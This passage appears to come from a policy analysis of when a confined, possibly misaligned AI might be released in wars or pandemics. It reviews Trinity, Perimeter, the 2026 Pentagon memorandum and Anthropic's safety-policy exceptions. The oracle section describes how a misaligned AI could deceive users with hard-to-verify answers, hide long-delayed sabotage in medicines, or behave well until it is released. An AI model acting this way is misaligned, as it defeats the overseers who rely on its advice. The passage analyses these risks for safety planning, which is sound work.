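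That is much more reassuring about wars than about AI, because wars need millions of people to cooperate for years. A ruler and a few technicians could release an AI in an afternoon, and replacing the ruler a month later would not undo the release.

Distrust is also harder to remedy than selfishness, because citizens who believe the enemy means to exterminate them may want to release the AI as much as their rulers do. Such fears can be reasonable. Paraguay probably lost more than half its population in its war against Argentina and Brazil in the 1860s.

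### The Trinity test

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb, in a test called Trinity, on 16 July 1945. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had asked colleagues at Berkeley whether such a bomb could set fire to the air. When two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can fuse and release energy. The bomb might heat the nearby air enough to start this reaction, which could then heat the next layer of air and spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe stayed and worked on the problem. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) reproduces an interview in which Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

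Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later made a more detailed calculation. Hot air loses energy by giving off radiation, so the fire can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts far more readily than anyone expected, and losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at worst the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then planned could have heated the air that much, and if a bigger one had, another kind of energy loss would have prevented the chain reaction. Their written report dates from 1946, a year after the test, and stayed secret until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

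Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for an AI. The physicists could be wrong about many details of nitrogen and still be right about the result, because conservation of energy limited what the reaction could do. No known law puts a similar limit on what a misaligned AI could do if it controlled an army's drones.

The best-known number in the story is much less reliable than the physics. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported an interview in which Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. (Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.) Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that the physicists' report contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. Bethe thought Compton had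 made the figure up "off the top of his head", and elsewhere said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent replies that Compton never corrected the article, though it made him look willing to gamble with humanity. The figure is therefore not evidence of the real risk, but it may be roughly what Compton considered acceptable.

If so, Compton's limit was strict. In 1945 the world had about 2.3 billion people, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed that many people every six hours on average. Someone who cared only about expected deaths would have accepted a much larger risk to shorten the war by a week, but Compton told Buck it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending mankind. The laboratory's optimist puts the AI's risk at 5%, which is more than 16,000 times Compton's limit.

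By the time of the Trinity test, slavery under the Nazis was no longer the alternative, because Germany had surrendered ten weeks earlier. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, but the Allies didn't know this. They sent the Alsos Mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers, into Europe behind the advancing armies. In Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before Trinity, the team found what its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, called "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons (quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*).

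The project carried on because the United States was still fighting Japan and because thousands of people had spent years building the bomb. The danger to the atmosphere was imaginary, but a real risk that was worth taking to build the bomb before Hitler did might not have been worth taking to defeat Japan a little sooner. Permission to release a dangerous AI in a war should therefore name the threat that justifies it and end when that threat ends.

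### Perimeter

In the 1980s Soviet leaders feared an American strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. American Pershing II missiles began arriving in West Germany in late 1983 and could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. The Soviets responded with Perimeter, a partly automatic system that went on duty in January 1985.

Former Soviet officers disagree about some details, but the outline is fairly clear. Perimeter normally lay dormant, and the leadership could activate it in a crisis. Once activated, it used sensors to check for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and tested whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch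 orders to the surviving missiles. Designers also considered a version without the officers, but the Soviet Union didn't adopt it.

Supporters of Perimeter argued that it made a hasty decision less likely. A leader who expected to die within ten minutes might launch on an uncertain warning, but could wait if he knew that retaliation would follow anyway. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five. Perimeter would not have reacted to that alarm, because no warhead had exploded.

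An AI laboratory could copy this feature by making release depend on something that has happened, such as the enemy crossing a particular river, instead of a forecast that the capital will fall in three weeks. The condition would still need careful wording. An accidental explosion that also cut the links to Moscow could have met Perimeter's conditions, leaving the decision to launch to the officers in the bunker.

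Perimeter is otherwise a weak precedent for releasing an AI. Its engineers could list everything that would make it act, and it could do only one thing. An AI planning a campaign would have a vast number of possible actions, and its makers could not list when it would choose each one. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it did little to deter the attack it was meant to answer. A government that hoped to deter an enemy with its AI would have to reveal it, which might provoke the enemy into attacking first.

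### The Pentagon memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". His memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, covers AI in general and does not mention releasing a confined system. But it settles in peacetime several questions that a government would face in an emergency.

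Hegseth tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He doesn't estimate either risk or distinguish between systems, though the strategy covers a range from chatbots for three million staff to AI agents for "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Moving quickly could easily be right for the chatbots but wrong for the agents.

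Hegseth doesn't define "imperfect alignment" either. Critics take it to mean misaligned AI, which is the natural reading in a document about AI. But elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" and "aligns" for policies that agree with each other, so he may partly mean that offices shouldn't wait until they all agree. Officials could cite the sentence to justify either using misaligned AI or going ahead without agreement.

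They must also approach trade-offs about risk "as if we were at war". This raises the release threshold, the highest risk from the AI at which releasing it is still worthwhile, even though the AI is no safer. If the AI would halve the danger, treating a 2% chance of disaster as 60% raises the threshold from 1% to 43%. A country that always reasons this way will accept wartime risks even when nobody is attacking it.

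The memorandum also shifts the burden of proof. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they slow experiments and fielding. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive "non-statutory requirements", rules that Congress hasn't written into law. These seem to include the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which already allows waivers. An office that refuses the chief AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days, but Hegseth sets no deadline for anyone to show that a new use of AI is safe.

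Suppliers must make it possible to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release. That is a short time, since one tester found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months. But the 30 days begin after the developer has finished its own tests, and by day 30 millions of people may have used the model. Their use should reveal many ordinary faults, though much less about how the model would behave on a secret network with access to weapons.

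In *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026) object that the department will measure success by how fast it adopts AI rather than whether the AI works. This is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also asks for measures of "mission impact", but not of reliability or safety. They also describe earlier military technologies that were oversold. In Vietnam, American generals expected electronic sensors to transform the battlefield, but the Viet Cong found simple ways around them. In the 1991 Gulf War, the military and its contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. Government auditors found that destroying a target took an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones. If officials similarly overestimate AI, they will set the acceptable risk too high.

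Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy memorandum doesn't mention ethical use. The memorandum doesn't explicitly withdraw the department's preference for meaningful human control of weapons, so commanders may interpret that preference differently, or ignore it.

The case for speed is still good in many uses. Commercial models improve so quickly that a year-old model may be far behind an enemy's, and slow approval can get soldiers killed, just as a faulty machine can. Hegseth wants units to try AI in the field and report problems within days, which would build experience before a crisis. Defense One notes that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy also called for rapid adoption. These arguments favour quick trials of systems that people can switch off, but they don't justify skipping tests on an AI that will choose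 targets, where a single failure might start a war.

The department moved quickly at first. Three days after signing the memorandum, Hegseth announced that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would be available on the department's networks, including classified ones. Within weeks, the Army awarded the software company Salesforce a ten-year, $5.6 billion contract for AI-enabled systems.

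### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, a developer can't forbid a military use that the law allows. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

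The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

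The government is reasonably worried about depending on a weapon that its supplier could alter or switch off in the middle of a battle, and elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights. But a developer would need the same ability to alter a model to repair one that turned out to be misaligned. An AI can also be too unreliable for a use that is lawful. In the imaginary war, the people who know that the AI has got round its rules work in the laboratory, and they would find it harder to refuse the government if refusing could ruin their employer.

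### Smaller wars

Most wars don't involve two great powers. Researchers counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether wars without great powers on both sides could add substantially to the danger from AI. They think these wars probably make both great-power war and catastrophic terrorism more likely. They are much less sure about the effect on loss of control of AI, which they call their most speculative topic and decline to quantify.

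If 61 wars each had a 0.1% chance per year of leading a desperate side to release a dangerous AI, the chance of at least one release would be about 6% a year. This assumes that the fighters can get such an AI, and Kempkey and colleagues stress that all their conclusions about AI in smaller wars depend on the same assumption. The easiest way to get one would be to download published weights, which a militia could do without building a laboratory.

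Kempkey and colleagues describe three routes from a smaller war to loss of control. One is hasty deployment. If making an AI safer also makes it slower or less capable, people short of time and money will be tempted by the less safe version. They accept that this depends on how much safety reduces performance. If researchers find ways to align AI with little loss of performance, the temptation largely disappears.

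A government might also give the AI more power once it is in use. A long war kills or drives away officials, and a weak government might let an AI take over intelligence, supply and administration because there is nobody else to do the work. A misaligned AI would then have more information and fewer people checking what it does. But AI could strengthen such a government by keeping better records and reducing corruption, especially if it helps officials instead of replacing them.

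Finally, people may fail to notice or stop an AI that has gone wrong. Inspectors can't easily enter a war zone. If power stations fail, people may not know whether the cause is the enemy, a bug or a rogue AI, and the computers may be in territory that no authority controls. AI systems from different sides could also interact in ways that none of their makers expected. Satellite pictures and AI-assisted monitoring may make war zones easier to observe, so Kempkey and colleagues suspect the larger problem could be getting anyone into a position to intervene.

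War may not make commanders reckless. A commander whose life depends on a machine may prefer one that always does the same thing, even if it is slower. An unpredictable system can fire on its own side, and a serious mistake can end a commander's career. If commanders are cautious for these reasons, war would delay the use of the least trustworthy AI.

Gambling for resurrection could override this caution. A side holding its ground has a lot to lose from an erratic machine and should choose the reliable one, but a leader close to defeat may want the erratic one because its results vary so widely. Researchers could test this by comparing how armies adopt new autonomous weapons when they are advancing, holding and retreating. If the prediction is right, a commander's caution early in a war is a poor guide to what the same country would do with a dangerous AI in the last three weeks of the war.

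## When the threat is a pandemic or a fatal illness

In the imaginary war, the case for release depended on officers being too slow to relay the AI's advice. That argument is weaker in a pandemic, because most of the delay comes from clinical trials and factories. During COVID-19, Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, so an AI that designed the same vaccine in a minute would have saved two days. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, eleven months after the design was settled.

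Moderna could design its vaccine so fast because researchers had spent years studying related viruses. For an unfamiliar disease, designing a vaccine might take months or fail altogether, and an AI could help much more.

### Advice without release

An AI could contribute some work that people can test before they rely on it, such as a vaccine design or a list of existing drugs worth trying. For this work, it only has to answer questions. Running automated laboratories, ordering lockdowns or sending supplies around a country would require it to act without approval for each step.

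AI has already saved lives by giving advice alone. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used AI to search medical knowledge for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested the drug on about 8,000 patients, 12% of those assigned to baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who received only the usual care. Nobody had to trust the software, because a trial that large would probably have exposed a bad suggestion.

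As in the war, the benefit of giving the AI control is only the improvement over taking its advice. If safe advice would cut a pandemic's chance of ending in disaster from 30% to 16%, and letting the AI run the whole response would cut it to 15%, handing over control is worthwhile only when the AI's risk is below about 1.2%.

But the advice may not be safe. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites an argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating a misaligned AI as an oracle, which only answers questions, offers little protection. One reason, given in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), is that an oracle could offer answers that are hard to verify and use them to carry out a plan its users know nothing about.

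Trials protect people against honest mistakes better than against sabotage. If 15,000 volunteers receive a vaccine and none suffers a particular injury, doctors can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one person in 5,000. A campaign that reached five billion people could still injure up to a million of them. A misaligned AI could also choose a harm that took years to appear. Sabotage is harder to hide in a simple product. Biologists can read every letter of an mRNA vaccine and check which protein it encodes, but they might not understand a new molecule.

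*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes studying the problem with chess players who receive advice from a program that may or may not be designed to help them win. The players might do best to ignore the advice, or to follow only the moves they understand. If the second rule worked well, it might also protect people who ask a much more powerful AI how to cure cancer. But it would exclude effective treatments that nobody understands yet. Doctors used aspirin for more than seventy years before anyone explained how it worked.

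Another approach is to remove the AI's reasons for manipulating anyone. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes two designs. A "low-bandwidth" oracle can choose only from a limited list of answers, such as which of ten candidate vaccines to test first. A "counterfactual" oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it would gain nothing by influencing readers. For example, a health ministry could ask every day for a forecast of hospital admissions. On one day in twenty, chosen at random, it would seal the answer unread and later score it against the actual number.

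The counterfactual design also helps with forecasts that change what they predict. If a ministry announces that a city's hospitals will soon be full, residents may flee and carry the virus elsewhere. The oracle would instead forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. However, both designs assume that the AI wants the reward its makers offer, which a team that suspects misalignment can't take for granted. They also require each task to be separate, so that the AI can't gain later from an answer it gives now, but a ministry would probably want an AI that could plan weeks ahead during a pandemic.

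Checking also takes time. If a disease kills 10,000 people a day, 1.8 million will die during a six-month trial, and officials will be under pressure to shorten it.

A confined AI can also end up in charge if people rely on it too heavily, as with the general staff that follows an AI's plans too closely. If a ministry receives 400 recommendations a day about where to send vaccines and nurses, its officials have 72 seconds to review each one in an eight-hour day. They could still refuse any of them, but in practice the AI would be running the response. The ministry could guard against this by letting people manage some districts without the AI. That would keep their skills in use, and comparing the districts would show how much the AI was helping.

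### Medical AI during COVID-19

In 2020, researchers rushed to build models that could diagnose COVID-19 or predict who would become seriously ill. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed research up to 7 April in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*. They examined 66 models and recommended none of them. One predicted severe illness in children. Its makers built it with data on 105 children, only eight of whom became severely ill, then tested it on the same children and reported a perfect score.

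Models that read chest X-rays and CT scans did no better. Roberts and colleagues, in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), found 2,212 studies from the first nine months of 2020. After screening, 61 were good enough to review in detail, and none described a model of potential clinical use. One common mistake was to use X-rays of children as the examples of people without COVID-19, so a model could score well by learning to tell children from adults.

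For the final version of their review, Wynants and colleagues screened 126,978 titles. They rated 606 models, or new tests of models, that predicted how the disease would develop:

| Risk of bias | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | 5% |
| Unclear | 32 | 5% |
| High | 545 | 90% |

The most common fault was too few patients. Many of the models were simple scoring systems that a doctor could work out on paper, but COVID-PRECISE's *Living Review*, a summary by the same group, reports that advanced AI was also prone to bias.

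Even the better studies suggest that a model's makers can overestimate it. Wynants and colleagues used the C index, which measures how well a model separates patients who will get worse from those who won't, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Among the studies with a low risk of bias, new models scored between 0.77 and 0.93 in the studies that introduced them, while models tested on other data scored between 0.56 and 0.78. The two ranges don't cover exactly the same models, but a government that relied on the makers' scores could still greatly overestimate how much of the danger an AI would remove.

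These programs were far weaker than the AI of 2026, so their failure is little evidence of what a current system could do. But people caused most of the faults, and in a new outbreak they would again be working in a great hurry, with few patients at first. A handful of models did perform adequately in sound studies, including QCovid, which estimates a person's risk of catching COVID-19 and dying from it. By late 2020 the need for AI diagnosis had largely passed, because ordinary tests were widely available.

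### Drug and vaccine design in 2026

AI can now do much more of the design work. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predict a protein's shape in minutes, and others propose new proteins that should attach to a chosen part of a virus. In 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300, and 16 worked.

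Candidate medicines still have to pass tests in cells, animals and people. Bostrom argues that even AI close to human level probably wouldn't reduce deaths from disease quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. AI could shorten the process by proposing candidates that are less likely to fail, or by designing vaccines for whole families of viruses before an outbreak. Neither requires letting the AI do more than give advice.

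A wider release could make the next pandemic more likely. Someone who can design a working viral genome might use that ability to make a treatment or a weapon. If a developer published a model's weights to help vaccine researchers, it could not take them back when the pandemic ended. Giving access to a few dozen trusted laboratories would provide much of the benefit, because only a limited number of places can make and test a vaccine.

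### Emergency authorization of medicines

American law normally requires a company to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works. But the U.S. Code's *Authorization For Medical Products For Use In Emergencies* lets the health secretary allow the use of an unapproved drug, device or biological product in an actual or potential emergency.

An official must first determine that there is an emergency or a serious threat of one. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA’s Related Authorities* (2018) gives the example of the homeland security secretary finding a significant potential for a domestic emergency. The health secretary then declares that circumstances justify emergency use, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers each product separately. It must conclude that:

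- the disease or other agent can cause serious or life-threatening illness;
- the available evidence makes it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective;
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks;
- there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

As far as practicable, patients must be told about the product's risks and their right to refuse it, and the manufacturer must report harmful effects. The FDA can revoke an authorization when the product no longer meets the conditions.

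"May be effective" is a low standard, and the FDA sometimes made mistakes in applying it. On 28 March 2020 it authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some COVID-19 patients, and on 15 June it withdrew the authorization because the drug was unlikely to work. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) describe heavy use of emergency authorizations during the pandemic and repeated political pressure from the Trump administration on health officials. For vaccines, which would go to healthy people, the FDA asked for more evidence, including large trials and at least two months of follow-up for half the participants.

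Parts of this procedure would also work for releasing an AI. A government could require officials to name one system and one use, and to show that no adequate alternative exists. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) has a section on early submissions, which let manufacturers prepare before an emergency. An AI developer could submit its test results early too, while officials still had time to read them.

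The comparison fails because the two kinds of harm are different. During the eleven weeks that hydroxychloroquine was authorized, it could directly harm only the people who took it, and doctors could stop prescribing it as soon as the evidence changed. An AI that had escaped human control might harm anybody, and revoking its authorization would not stop it. A misaligned AI could also behave well until its release, whereas a drug works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. People in other countries can't refuse the release of an AI the way a patient can refuse a drug.

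An AI that only designs medicines needs no such exception. The FDA can authorise the medicine, and the AI can stay confined.

### Bostrom's argument from individual mortality

In a 2026 working paper, Bostrom extends the reasoning of Miller's dying person to everyone, since ageing will eventually kill us all. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a dying patient, and asks when launching it would be best for the people now alive.

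The first model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine could give everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy when

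(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make the AI safer, so the second model lets the AI's risk fall by a fixed percentage each year. It gives these best waiting times, which depend on the AI's risk today:

| Yearly fall in the AI's risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
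| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

When progress is slow, an early launch can be the better choice because waiting achieves little. Some of these results are sensitive to assumptions. For example, if people value future years 3% less for each year of delay, an AI whose risk is stuck at 50% should never be launched.

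Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished AI to study. In one version of the model, the risk then falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, which would take it from 20% to about 14% in under four months. He advises developing the AI quickly and then pausing before releasing it ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). These rates are unmeasured assumptions. If they are roughly right, a government that skipped the pause because of an emergency would give up the most useful months of safety work.

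Bostrom's closest case to a pandemic is one in which the death rate doubles just as the AI becomes available. This shortens the best pause for an AI with a 20% risk from 1.3 years to under seven months in one scenario, but the best pause for an AI with a 50% risk stays at 1.3 years. In this model, doubling the death rate kills an extra 2.5% of people each year, or about 200 million. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused roughly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 combined, so a similar pandemic would hardly change the best time to launch.

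Bostrom gets the 2.5% annual death rate by dividing one by the 40 years that people have left on average, as if everyone had the same chance of dying each year. This overstates the deaths during a short delay about threefold, because most people die old and 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With 0.8% in the same formula, the best wait for an AI whose risk is 20% and falling by 10% a year rises from eight months to nearly eleven years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the case for launching within months still largely disappears in this example.

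### Whose lives the calculation covers

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the model ignores future generations and counts people's welfare instead of their preferences. Many people who would like to live for a thousand years would still refuse even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. Häggström thinks a developer should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence, and calls Bostrom's silence about consent elitist.

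Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge with your family in the car. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone. You would refuse, and you would be horrified if the driver didn't ask. Bostrom could answer that the passengers in his example are already dying, so more than five minutes is at stake. This is a good reply about the size of the benefit, but the driver would still need the passengers' permission.

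In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied to similar criticism that concern for existing people is only part of a sensible moral view. He added that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live. A critic answered that most people would regard human extinction as a catastrophe even if everyone alive died happy. The critic also argued that earlier generations following Bostrom's reasoning would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality.

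Existing people also have different interests. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life. A patient with one year left should accept a risk of death of up to 95%, while a healthy young person with 60 years left should accept only 25%. But a single launch would expose both to the same risk. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, including the sick, favours an earlier launch. Unlike a surgeon, who can respect each patient's choice, a developer that follows the dying patient's preference also imposes that patient's choice of risk on the young person.

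Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people should accept more. This difference can make safety research backfire. Suppose a selfish developer will launch at any risk below 50%, and its AI carries a 60% risk. If other researchers share a technique that lowers this to 40%, the developer launches, and the rest of the world faces a 40% risk from an AI that would otherwise have stayed confined.

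The paper considers ways to extend life without superintelligence, although another reader objected that Bostrom had neglected them. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. But the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. In reply to a reader who favoured cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), Bostrom said that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

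A confined AI could help with that research. Some seriously ill Americans can already take unapproved drugs under a programme called expanded access, and one of them could agree to try a drug the AI had designed. If the drug failed, it could kill the patient, who had accepted that risk, but it wouldn't kill anyone else.

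## Emergency exceptions in company policies and laws

American law sets out how officials may authorise an unproven medicine in an emergency. Several AI companies and governments have written emergency exceptions for AI, most of them much shorter. These exceptions differ in what must happen before anyone may use them, who decides, whom the decision-makers must tell, and when the permission ends.

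### Anthropic's clause of 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework for advanced AI. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) committed the company to pausing training or delaying release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities, but said it could imagine loosening these limits substantially in "a situation of extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, if AI would help with the defence.

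In the example, the catastrophe is likely, there is little time left, and the AI would reduce the danger. The only other thing a team needs to compare the two dangers is the risk from Anthropic's own AI, which the example omits. An AI could help against the rogue state and still be more likely than the rogue state to cause a disaster.

The clause appears among the rules for updating the policy. The board of directors had to approve updates after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. Loosening the limits in an emergency would presumably have required the same steps. Anthropic also promised to act only in consultation with governments and to present its case publicly as far as possible. But it didn't name any governments, and a company can consult officials and still go ahead over their objections. It also didn't set a date for restoring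 the limits.

Anthropic was much more exact about emergencies that called for tighter limits. If staff found during training that a model had passed the next danger level, they had to lock down access to its weights immediately. The chief executive and the head of information security would then meet to decide whether to delete them. This greater detail may be because a company can picture its own model failing a test more easily than it can picture a rogue state's AI programme. But people under threat tend to interpret vague permissions generously, so the clause that allowed looser limits needed detail most.

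According to a footnote, a model might need fewer safeguards if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved. But other companies releasing equally dangerous models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to pose a catastrophic risk. The stated reason was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

### From emergencies to marginal risk

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe how the second version of the policy broadened the exception. In the May 2025 edition, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer posed a serious risk to the world because it had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading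 the US government to regulate.

In 2023 Anthropic would have loosened its limits because its AI might help prevent a catastrophe. Under the later footnote, the AI only had to add little to an existing danger, even if it did nothing to prevent one. This reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what is already there.

Suppose four developers each have an AI with a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which safeguards would cut to 5%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 19% when all four use safeguards and 59% when none do. One developer's safeguards lower the chance of a disaster from 31% to 19% if its three rivals also use them, but only from 59% to 51% if the rivals don't. Each developer's safeguards therefore seem to matter less the more reckless the others are, and if all four drop them for this reason, the chance of a disaster rises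 to 59%.

Eight percentage points may look small beside 59. If the disaster would kill everyone, however, they amount to more than 600 million expected deaths.

The marginal argument is much better for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who can already download a model that helps with making a pathogen gains little from a second, equally good one, so withholding the second may achieve almost nothing. But if a misaligned AI escapes from one company, another company's AI can still escape too. A policy could therefore allow marginal reasoning about misuse but forbid it for misalignment. Neither the 2025 footnote nor the rules that replaced it make this distinction.

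### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had found the old thresholds ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models appeared before such studies could finish. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some safeguards were beyond any single company. RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

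In the policy itself, Anthropic described the problem as one of collective action, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated its plans for itself, which hold regardless of what rivals do, from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

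The argument assumes that a pause would not change what other companies or governments do. Williams and Freund think the collective-action problem is real, but they point out that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act. They also found that Anthropic's lobbying for regulation fell short of what its own reasoning called for. They made that criticism in March, and it has weakened somewhat since Amodei published an early outline of possible legislation in November.

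Karnofsky, who described the deployment problem in 2022, later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite. He defends the rewrite by arguing that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced a very costly pause, with little public benefit if other developers carried on, so staff were under pressure to conclude that no model had crossed it. Karnofsky also doubted that using the old exception would have alarmed the public. He thought it might instead have taught other developers that they could drop a safety commitment once it became inconvenient.

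Events since then fit the first part of this defence. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research. The threshold concerns AI-driven research doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic made this admission less than nine months after removing the heaviest penalty for making it. But the models had become far more capable in the meantime, so Anthropic might have made the same admission under the old policy.

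Williams and Freund compare three options the company had. It could have honoured its commitment to pause, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have rewarded staff for arguing that the added risk was small. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They disliked this third option at first but came to prefer it, because they think an honest policy is better than one that nobody will follow. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

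As a fourth option, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and narrowed the exception to something like the 2023 clause, with an outside approver and an end date. The company might still have fallen behind its competitors when there was no emergency. But it would have had less incentive to play down marginal risk, because a small marginal risk would no longer have been enough to qualify for the exception.

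### A commitment that depends on being ahead

Appendix A of the July 2026 policy contains the main conditional commitments. If Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed until it has that argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Separately, if all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, again delaying if necessary.

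Williams and Freund say Anthropic has reversed its baseline. It used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now starts from looser safeguards and tightens them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

The reversal also shifts the burden of proof to those who want a delay. They now need clear evidence about every relevant competitor under Appendix A, whereas the old footnote required those who wanted to loosen the safeguards to point to a reckless rival. Companies keep their strongest models secret, so such evidence will rarely exist, and the default in uncertain cases is now to go ahead.

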